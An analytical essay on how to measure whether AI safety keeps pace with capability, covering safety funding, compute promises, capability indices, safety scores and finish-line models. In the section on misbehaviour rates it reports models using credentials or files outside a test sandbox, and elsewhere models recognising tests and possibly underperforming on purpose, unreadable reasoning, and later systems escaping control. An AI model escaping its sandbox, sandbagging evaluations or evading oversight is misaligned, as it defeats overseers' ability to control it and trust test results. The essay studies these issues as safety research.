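Public figures for safety funding cover individual funds and pledges and are hard to add up. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, had over £27 million for some 60 research projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* converts this to $34 million and calls the fund one of the largest for independent safety research. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to spending the fund's total about every seven and a half hours.

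The comparison gives a sense of scale but not a ratio of safety to capability spending, because Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving customers and of its own safety research, and the Alignment Project is one fund among several. A single large donor could also change the comparison. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its foundation had committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to be invested in the year from March 2026. OpenAI didn't say in its answer how the money would be divided between the two causes. If most of the first billion went to safety research, the amount would be more than twenty times the Alignment Project's funding.

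Some funding could be classified as either safety or capability spending. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, left to found Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to advance capability while keeping safety ahead of it. It has raised a reported $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). If that counts as safety funding, it is more than 200 times the Alignment Project's funding; otherwise, it widens the gap between capability and safety spending.

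The best-known spending target comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. If the rest went to capability, developers would spend at most two dollars on capability for every dollar on safety.

### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence. It set up a new team called Superalignment to do this and said it expected other teams to contribute. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The *New Yorker* later found, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1 to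 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The phrase "secured to date" matters even more, because it ties the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the 2023 figure is the base, 20 percent is about 20,600 chips. Even if OpenAI had set them all aside permanently, they would have made up 5 percent of its capacity in 2024 and 1.2 percent in 2025. If the promise meant 5 percent a year, the 2025 share would have been 0.3 percent.

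In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the promise in a post reproduced by Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024), committing OpenAI to allocate at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company." This version is more demanding in that it no longer limits the 20 percent to computing power secured by 2023. But it also counts safety work other than aligning superintelligence, such as blocking harmful requests to a chatbot, which makes it much easier to meet. Outsiders can't check either version without OpenAI's internal records.

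### What counts as safety research

Even with access to the records, it would be hard to separate safety effort from capability effort, because much research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests a compulsory minimum share of compute for safety, warns that the distinction between safety and capability research would be "very difficult for a regulator to draw", because companies know far more about their research than regulators do and most research will probably be a mixture of the two.

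Suppose a developer uses 10 percent of its research compute for work that only improves safety, 70 percent for work that only improves capability, and 20 percent for work that does both. Its safety share is 10 percent if the mixed work counts as capability research and 30 percent if it counts as safety research. Even an auditor with perfect access could find that the developer had either missed or exceeded a 20 percent target, depending on how the mixed work was classified. A target also gives the developer a reason to count mixed work as safety research. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

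Dividing work that advances both safety and capability in proportion to its effects would be fairer, but it requires estimating those effects. In one AI Futures Project scenario, a company uses 25 percent of its compute for safety, 5 percent for capability and the rest to serve customers. The scenario assumes that the safety work advances capability as much as using another 5 percent of the company's compute for capability would. Counting this side effect lowers the ratio of safety to capability from 5:1 to 2.5:1, but the lower figure depends entirely on a guess about the size of the effect.

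### From effort to progress

Even an undisputed effort ratio would not be a progress ratio. The square-root rule for capability research in *Agreements Have a Clock* is one case of a common assumption, which is that progress is a constant multiplied by effort raised to some power. Let E be safety effort and F capability effort in a given year. If safety and capability have comparable units, their gains are

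ΔS = a × E^m and ΔC = b × F^n.

The constants a and b describe how productive each kind of research is. The powers m and n describe how quickly returns diminish: with a power of 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, while with a power of 0.5 it adds only 41 percent. Dividing one equation by the other gives the increment ratio from the previous section:

ΔS/ΔC = (a/b) × (E^m / F^n).

If effort is equal, this becomes (a/b) × E^(m − n), which equals 1 at every level of effort only when a = b and m = n.

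In the simplest case, capability and safety progress both grow with the same power of effort. If that power is 0.5, as in the square-root rule, 20 times the effort yields √20, or about 4.5, times the progress. The table shows capability progress per unit of safety progress for several safety shares, assuming all other research effort goes to capability.

| Safety's share of research effort | Effort ratio | Progress ratio, power 1 | Progress ratio, power 0.5 | Progress ratio, power 0.25 |
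|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 9.9 | 3.2 |

With diminishing returns, a lopsided split of effort produces a less lopsided split of progress, and correcting it slows capability progress only slightly. Under the square-root rule, a developer that raises safety's share of effort from 5 to 20 percent doubles its safety progress, while reducing capability's share from 95 to 80 percent slows capability progress by about 8 percent.

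These results are sensitive to the constants. Suppose safety research is a quarter as productive as capability research, perhaps because its results are harder to measure. Equal effort then gives capability four times the progress, and under the square-root rule safety would need 16 times as much effort as capability to keep up. If safety research is four times as productive, a sixteenth of the effort is enough. A target of one third could therefore be far too low or far higher than equal progress requires.

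If the powers are unequal, the progress ratio changes as the field grows, even when the effort ratio stays the same. For example, if the power is 0.25 for safety and 0.5 for capability, and both sides increase their effort 16-fold, safety progress doubles while capability progress quadruples. Soares's serial research is the extreme case, with a power close to zero. Headcount growth rates also need to be adjusted for the power. Under the square-root rule, a safety field that grows by 21 percent a year increases its yearly progress by 10 percent a year.

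The formula also treats effort as a single number, although people and compute are not interchangeable. One way to include both is to make progress proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of their compute. A team that expected 20 percent of a company's compute and got 1 to 2 percent would then make between 22 and 32 percent of the progress it had planned with the same headcount. One source told Kahn that Superalignment published some research but lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas, which is consistent with this estimate.

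Estimating the constants and the powers requires data on how much safer AI systems became as the effort changed, as well as counts of researchers, grants or chips.

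## Measuring results by capability scores and safety scores

To measure progress rather than effort, we need scores for the AI systems themselves. Capability scores are reasonably good. Two organisations publish series covering several years of models, and the series broadly agree. Safety scores are harder to interpret, because a model can do better on a safety test by being safer, by being more capable, or by recognising that it is being tested.

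### Two scales for the same progress

How fast capability seems to grow depends heavily on the benchmark, or standard set of test problems. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the new model more than doubles its predecessor's score on a test of remote work, from 17.9 to 41.3 percent, but gains only about six points on a test of computer use, from 83.5 to 89.3 percent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and gives each model the score that best explains its results. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch sets the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI estimated yearly improvement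 at about 0.6 units, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is 12.4 points on the current scale.

At the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's frontier series, at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

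The other series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR runs each model on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t. Such a curve has the form

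p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of two hours would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon has grown exponentially. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the full series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The table compares the two measures, and most of its horizons come from METR's January 2026 figures.

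| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings above one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 minutes | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours | 9.5 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by 29 points and the horizon grew by a factor of about 200. The last column shows that these are much the same progress, although the index seems to rise steadily and the horizon explosively. A 200-fold increase is 7.7 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a little under 4 points on the index. This is why Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons when it compares the two series.

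Progress therefore appears to speed up on a plot of the horizon in minutes, even when the doubling time is constant. A bend in the line after taking logarithms is a better sign of real acceleration, and both series have one. Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that METR's series sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

The two measures can still give different results for individual models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same index score, but Opus 4.5's horizon is 50% longer. Two versions of the same index can also differ. Epoch's version places Fable 5 ahead of Claude Opus 5, by 162.5 to 161.6. Anthropic's version places Opus 5 slightly ahead, by 162.1 to 161, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a blogger's review of that model's safety report. Differences of a point or two are well within the margin of error.

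### Where the capability tests run out

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It posted the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and it had added no later model by September. The task suite could barely distinguish a model with a true horizon of 32 hours from one with a true horizon of 256 hours, because both would solve nearly every task. Those horizons are three doublings apart, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate.

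Estimates are also less stable close to the limit. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or about one month of progress at the 89-day doubling rate. The choice of tasks has affected estimates more. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's original suite and 214 minutes on the larger one it introduced in January 2026.

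An outside critique, *How to game the METR plot*, shows that a few tasks can determine a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50 percent horizon was originally estimated at 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The critique objects to drawing conclusions about AGI timelines or national competition from just 14 samples. The small sample is a good reason to distrust a single model's horizon, but a much weaker reason to distrust a trend that spans seven years and about 13 doublings.

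METR also says its tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human completion times come from people with as little context as a new employee. METR found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. Models also may not fail evenly across tasks of similar length. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

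Other tests are reaching their limits too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it must do without writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because people can monitor a model's reasoning only if they can read it. GPT-6 Astra comes close to solving the whole test suite, so the plausible range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

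### Speed thresholds

A speed threshold requires extra precautions when capability starts to grow unusually fast, whatever level it has reached. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for AI systems that automate AI research, because faster research makes many dangers worse rather than leading to one particular harm that could be estimated. The procedure is to choose a measure of progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks the trend.

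Such a threshold has to treat short bursts and long, mild accelerations consistently. Let g be the usual progress per year, and suppose progress runs at m times that pace for T years. Capability then gains m × g × T, when it would normally have gained g × T. The extra progress is

(m − 1) × g × T.

If g is a normal year's progress, three months at five times the usual pace adds 4 × g × ¼ = g beyond normal progress. A year at twice the usual pace adds 1 × g × 1, which is also g. Six months at three times the pace or one month at thirteen times the pace adds the same amount. On the ECI, where g is 14 points, three months at five times the pace gains 17.5 points instead of the normal 3.5, and a year at twice the pace gains 28 instead of 14, so the excess is 14 points in both cases.

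The same amount of extra progress can be more dangerous when it comes early. The burst adds 17.5 points in three months, while development at twice the usual pace takes seven and a half months to add as many. The burst therefore gives safety researchers four and a half months less before models at that level arrive. If the burst ends there and the usual pace resumes, both paths have gained 28 points after a year, but the burst path has the more capable models for most of that year.

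The formula also works only on a scale where normal progress is a straight line. Suppose someone set the threshold in minutes of time horizon. With a constant doubling time of 196 days, both the horizon and the rate at which it gains minutes grow 3.6-fold every year. After about 15 months, the horizon would be gaining minutes at five times the original pace, which would set off the alarm even though the trend hadn't changed. Setting the threshold in doublings avoids this.

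Choosing the baseline is harder. The recent pace of 14 points a year is 2.3 times the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, and the industry has already kept it up for two years. By Epoch's figures, progress after April 2024 was only 1.9 times as fast as before, at 15 points a year compared with 8. If a rule had required progress to stay below twice the usual pace, the industry would have broken it on the first baseline and narrowly complied on the second. If regulators instead keep updating the baseline, each acceleration eventually becomes part of the usual pace.

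This is already a practical problem. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was 1.88 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits of the data. METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, for a later internal model. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. The next day, it said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

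thezvi is right that an estimate of 1.88 with that interval cannot rule out 2. Over a year, the difference between them is 1.7 ECI points, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. No capability index now available could settle the question, so a sensible rule would say in advance what a developer must do when the interval includes the threshold.

Surveys and output counts are not obviously better evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and infers that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others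 at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, progress need not have doubled, because it also depends on compute. Under the square-root rule in the previous section, doubling labour alone would speed up progress by 41 percent.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Researchers first have to show that a safety score measures something other than capability. Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took the scores of dozens of language models on a set of capability benchmarks and extracted the one component that explained most of the differences between models. They used this component as a general capability score and correlated it with the models' results on each safety benchmark. Many of the correlations were high, so developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, the practice the title refers to.

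The study extended the trend test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022 from single methods to whole benchmarks. If a safety score has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, capability statistically accounts for 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variation between models. A race model that plotted this score against capability would mostly be comparing capability with itself, so safety would seem to keep up however little safety research anyone did. A safety score with a strong negative correlation is not independent of capability either. For example, a test that gives models higher scores for knowing less about making weapons will tend to show safety falling as models' general knowledge grows.

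A correlation across models does not show why the two scores move together. Newer models have had more general training and more safety training, so the scores would correlate even if each kind of training affected only its own score. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Ren's method can rule out using a safety score as a separate axis in a race model. Researchers who want to establish that a score measures safety also have to show that it responds to safety work and predicts behaviour that matters.

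### The measured safety tax

One way to separate the effects is to compare a single model before and after safety training. The capability the model loses is the measured safety tax, which is one part of the full burden of building a system safely. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) collects several such measurements, most of them small. An early study of training on human ratings reported "minimal regressions" on language tasks. A recent method designed to protect capabilities lowered performance by less than 1 percent on most benchmarks, and by up to 2.67 percent in mathematics and coding. Another study found that reasoning suffered more than other abilities.

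Young's own contribution is a geometric theory of when such a tax must exist. A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one particular direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another makes it more capable at some task. Safety training moves the point by at most a distance B, because larger changes would disrupt the model too much. The safety gain ΔS is how far the point moves in the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is how far it moves in the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the best achievable safety gain for a given capability change is

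ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

If the directions are at right angles, cos α is 0 and sin α is 1. Training can then use the whole distance B for safety and leave capability unchanged. At other angles, holding capability fixed limits the safety gain to B sin α. Young defines the tax rate τ as cos² α, so this gain is B√(1 − τ). With capability fixed, a tax rate of 0.1 still allows 95 percent of the maximum safety gain, while a rate of 0.9 allows 32 percent.

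Because the tax rate is the squared cosine, it doesn't show whether a safety gain raises or lowers capability. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but moving the full distance in the safety direction raises capability by B/2 at 60 degrees and lowers it by B/2 at 120. Only the loss at 120 degrees is a tax in the ordinary sense. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but by the equation this is true only at 180 degrees. At 0 degrees safety and capability rise together, which is the situation that *Safetywashing* warned about. A race model that uses the theory must therefore include the sign of the cosine as well as τ.

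The theory also predicts that only part of the tax can shrink as models grow. The part that remains, τ₀, comes from capabilities that overlap with safety for reasons inherent in the data. The rest comes from capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, d. If m′ unrelated capabilities point in random directions, they add about m′/d to the tax rate. A hundred of them add 2.4 percent in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2 percent in one with 8,192. But this part doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

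All of this assumes that safety and capability are each a linear direction at one layer of the model, and that changes are small enough for linear approximations to hold. Young notes that the agreement with earlier results was found after the fact and that other theories would fit them too. The most doubtful assumption is that one direction can represent safety. The evidence for it comes from refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, but a model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a poison might still cheat on its tasks.

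A low tax makes a safeguard easier to adopt. At 14 ECI points a year, a developer that gives up one point loses only 26 days. But the tax does not measure safety progress, because a safeguard that does nothing to improve safety can also have a tax of zero.

### Misbehaviour rates and risk ratings

System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, contain more direct evidence. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often five models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The table also includes the models' scores for rediscovering known software vulnerabilities when Anthropic's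 Fable 5.2 page lists them.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Vulnerabilities rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 78.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 89.6% |

The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is far too large to be chance. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. The sandbox rate also does not simply follow capability. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the vulnerability score rose by three points and the sandbox rate fell by more than four fifths. When the score rose another eight points, the rate barely changed. This suggests that Anthropic changed something specific about how it trains models, though three models are too few to be sure.

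It is less certain that behaviour outside the tests improved as much. The two versions of the new model voiced suspicions of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a fraction s of scenarios. If it misbehaves at rate r the rest of the time, the measured rate is

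(1 − s) × r.

If s is one half, a measured rate of 3.1 percent means a true rate of 6.2 percent. For suspicion to explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5, s would need to have risen from zero to 92 percent. That is an extreme assumption, so some of the improvement is probably real, but its size depends on s and on how models behave when they are suspicious.

Anthropic's overall risk rating moved in the opposite direction, from "very low" for Mythos 5 in June 2026 to "low" for Mythos 5.2. The change seems to have come with a model in between, since thezvi writes that the risk "remains" low. The two labels are close enough that Anthropic (2026) had to correct the Mythos 5 card, whose summary had said "low" where the full assessment said "very low".

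A model's misbehaviour rate can fall while its risk rating rises, because risk also depends on what the model can do when it misbehaves and how widely people use it. Expected harm is roughly the number of high-stakes uses, times the rate of misbehaviour, times the chance that nobody stops it, times the damage per incident. The sandbox rate fell by a factor of 12.6, but if use grew fivefold and the damage per incident threefold, expected harm would still rise by 19 percent. Anthropic had made a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was the "best-aligned" it had released and also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

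The rating is therefore closer to what a race model needs, since it is at least about risk, but it is much less precise. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview considers monitoring during training, experience with earlier models, and abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people can't read. Staff weigh this evidence and choose a word. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean twice the risk, which is modest, or twenty times the risk, which is alarming. The rating can also change because the evidence became weaker, even if the model is no more dangerous. thezvi agrees with the rating for Mythos 5.2 but worries about how Anthropic reached it. In each card, Anthropic argues only that the newest model differs little from the last one, so many small changes could add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

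### What "three years ahead" would mean

Some people state the gap in years instead of using scores. An online calculation called the Capability-Alignment Race Model puts capability about three years ahead of alignment, with the gap growing by six months each year. Years are appealing because they seem to give capability and alignment a common unit.

The unit works well for comparing two AI companies. If one company's best model has the index score that the frontier reached eight months ago, the company is eight months behind. Safety has no ECI score, but a natural way to define its lag uses Carlsmith's safety range, the highest capability that developers can handle safely. If the safety range in late 2026 covers only models like those of late 2023, safety is three years behind capability. GPT-4 had the top score in late 2023, at 126 points, so the gap would be about 36 points.

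On this definition, if the gap grows by half a year annually, each year of safety research extends the safety range by half a year's worth of capability progress. If safety is now three years behind, methods adequate for today's models would arrive in six years (3 ÷ 0.5).

One could also define the gap as the wait for safety methods that work on current models. The wait would be three years for today's models and three and a half for next year's. Let r be the number of years of capability progress that safety covers in one calendar year, and let L be how many years the safety range is behind capability. The wait for today's level is then L/r years, and it grows by (1 − r)/r years each year. Setting the wait to three years and its annual growth to half a year gives r = ⅔ and L = 2. With the same two headline numbers, safety research therefore moves a third faster than under the first definition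 and is only two years behind.

A gap measured in years also depends on the pace of capability progress. A gap of 28 ECI points is two years at 14 points a year and nearly five at 6 points a year. If AI development slowed and safety research carried on as before, the reported gap in years could grow even as the situation improved.

Anyone can check the capability half of the estimate against a published index. The safety half requires showing that current methods are good enough for models up to some date but not for later ones, and no agreed test exists for this. Anthropic's "low" rating would imply that current methods are good enough for Mythos 5.2 in the uses Anthropic considered, which would put the gap near zero. Someone who wants assurance against rare catastrophes might conclude that these methods are not good enough even for the models of 2023. The two could disagree in this way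 while both accepting every measurement in the system cards. The growth figure is even harder to check, because it requires two estimates of the gap, made some years apart to the same standard. "Three years" is best understood as a judgement about how much safety is enough, and it provides no independent evidence that capability is ahead.

### What a usable safety score would need

A safety score used in a race model must change when safety methods change and stay the same when only capability changes. The cleanest test is to train the same base model with and without a safety method and compare the scores. Repeating this on models of different sizes would show whether the method still works as capability grows, which a single correlation across the industry can't show.

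The score would also have to measure the same thing in successive generations of models. Running old and new models through identical scenarios, as Anthropic did with its sandbox, is a good start, but it does not help if newer models recognise the scenarios. Anterola and colleagues describe trials measuring how much Claude models help people with biological protocols relevant to weapons. The measured benefit rose from 1.82 times with Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the reversal may be noise, but Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and underperformed. Testers could report results separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion in the model's output, although the output may not reveal every case.

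The hardest requirement is linking scores to hazard. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. For cybercrime, they have data to work with. They start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and use test results to judge how much AI adds. For biology, they don't give a number, because sophisticated attacks almost never happen, nobody has observed a complete one succeed, and the casualty counts are hypothetical. An irreversible loss of control over AI also lacks past cases to estimate from, since it can't have happened before.

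Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to a misbehaviour score raised to some power ε. If ε is 1, the 12.6-fold improvement in the sandbox test cut the hazard by the same factor. If ε is 0.5, it cut the hazard 3.5-fold, and if the test is unrelated to catastrophe, ε is 0 and the hazard did not change. Data on smaller failures could help narrow this range. If models that misbehaved less in the sandbox test also caused fewer unauthorised intrusions in ordinary use, researchers could estimate a positive ε for those incidents. They would still have to assume that whatever prevents the small incidents also prevents the catastrophic one.

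## Finish lines and the amount of safety each capability level needs

Even if a safety score tracked hazard perfectly, we would still need to determine how high it has to be. The simplest answer is a finish line. A note that circulated on forums for alignment researchers defines one for capability and one for alignment. Capability reaches its line when AI systems become powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Alignment reaches its line when researchers know how to align those systems. In this model, humanity loses if capability finishes first. If alignment does, humanity gets past the first dangerous system, but researchers still have to keep up with every stronger one.

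The note's author thought it worryingly likely that alignment would be late, but didn't have much confidence in the model. The model is convenient because it compares two dates, so nobody has to find a common unit for capability and safety.

### Two uncertain dates

An example with made-up numbers shows how to compare the two dates when both are uncertain. Suppose dangerous capability arrives in 5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and sufficient safety arrives in 8 years on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years. Suppose also that the two dates are independent and normally distributed.

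Let D be the number of years by which safety is late. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. D therefore has a mean of 8 − 5 = 3 years and a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47 years. Safety comes first if D is negative, which has probability

P = Φ(−3/4.47) ≈ 0.25,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

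| Case | Mean of D (years) | Standard deviation | Chance that safety is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| Capability 2 years later | 1 | 4.47 | 0.41 |
| Capability 2 years later, safety 1 year later | 2 | 4.47 | 0.33 |
| Both 2 years later | 3 | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| Capability 6 years later | −3 | 4.47 | 0.75 |
| Safety's standard deviation 2 instead of 4 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.14 |
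| Correlation of 0.5 between the dates | 3 | 3.46 | 0.19 |

A two-year delay in capability raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.41, but half of that gain disappears if safety also slips by one year. Only the net delay counts, so bringing safety forward by two years would help as much as pushing capability back by two. The size of the slip depends on how heavily safety research relies on strong models. One reason to expect some slip, noted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that researchers studying weaker systems often can't tell whether their results will hold for more powerful ones.

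The last two rows may be surprising. Safety is likely to lose here, so it wins mostly when something unexpected happens, such as alignment turning out to be easy. Anything that makes surprises rarer lowers its chances, including being more certain that the problem takes about eight years. A positive correlation also lowers them, because when AI research goes unusually well, both dates come earlier and the gap between them remains. Someone who is quite sure that safety is behind on average still needs to say how uncertain they are about the two dates, because the same three-year lag gives a chance of success from 0.14 to 0.25 in these examples.

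### Estimating safety's date

Forecasters have tried to predict when advanced AI will arrive, but hardly anyone has predicted when safety will be sufficient. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, tries to estimate the remaining work by comparing AI safety with older engineering problems. It estimates that AI safety has received around 10,000 person-years of work so far (range 3,600 to 27,000), compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines reasonably safe and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme. Most of these figures are rough estimates from language models, which disagreed considerably about AI safety. The post's gut-feeling estimate is that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done.

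The post assumes that the field grows by about 20 percent a year, so in five years it will have done two and a half times as much total work as it has now, and alignment will be 25 to 50 percent done. If that growth continues and alignment is 10 percent done today, finishing it will require ten times as much cumulative work, which takes ln 10/ln 1.2, or about 13 years. Starting from 20 percent, it would take about 9 years. If the field grew by 50 percent a year, as the post recommends, it would take six to eight years.

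The older problems give a much wider range of estimates. If alignment is as big a job as steam-engine safety, a field with 10,000 person-years behind it and 20 percent growth would finish in two to six years. If it is as big as Apollo, the same field would take 32 years. The post describes both comparisons as somewhat implausible and puts the likely answer between them. If alignment is more like the great open problems of mathematics, which few people can work on and money does little to speed up, person-years can't be used to estimate a finish date.

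These calculations also assume that doubling the effort doubles the progress. Under the square-root rule for research effort, the waits of 9 and 13 years would roughly double.

The finish line also depends on how much risk is acceptable. According to the post, there will probably be a long final stage in which researchers already know broadly what to do but are still reducing the chance of failure. Someone who would accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could consider the work finished years before someone who insists on 0.1 percent.

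### Staying ahead

Aligning the first dangerous system is necessary but not sufficient, because later systems could still escape control. In *leogao's Shortform*, leogao describes this as a proof by induction, using a thought experiment about AI systems that build their own successors. The base case is that the first system in the chain is aligned, and the induction step is that each system can align the next one as well as build it. leogao thinks current models might come close to satisfying the base case if they are almost capable enough to start such a chain, which leogao stresses is a big assumption. The worry is about the induction step, because the proof fails if any system can build its successor but not align it.

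The risk over many generations of AI depends on whether alignment gets easier along the way. If every generation has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as more generations follow. If the first generation has a 10 percent chance of going wrong and that chance halves each time, the chance that none ever does is about 81 percent. Coming first in the race is therefore worth a lot if the risk keeps halving, but almost nothing over a long enough future if the risk stays constant.

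EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* has no finish line. It divides AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative systems and tracks how fast each kind can propagate itself, how often people developing cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones, and how quickly developers detect and fix misbehaviour. In a good outcome, uncooperative systems always remain a small share of the total. EleutherAI sets the threshold for high risk at 10 percent but says the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. This kind of model suits people who think of AI safety as something like public health, where officials have to keep a danger low indefinitely.

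### The safety range and the capability frontier

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) replaces the single finish line with a condition that applies at every capability level. A developer's capability frontier must stay within its safety range, which means the developer never develops or deploys AI more powerful than it can handle safely. "Power" includes both what a system is able to do and what people allow it to do, so a developer can also move its frontier by giving a model more or less freedom.

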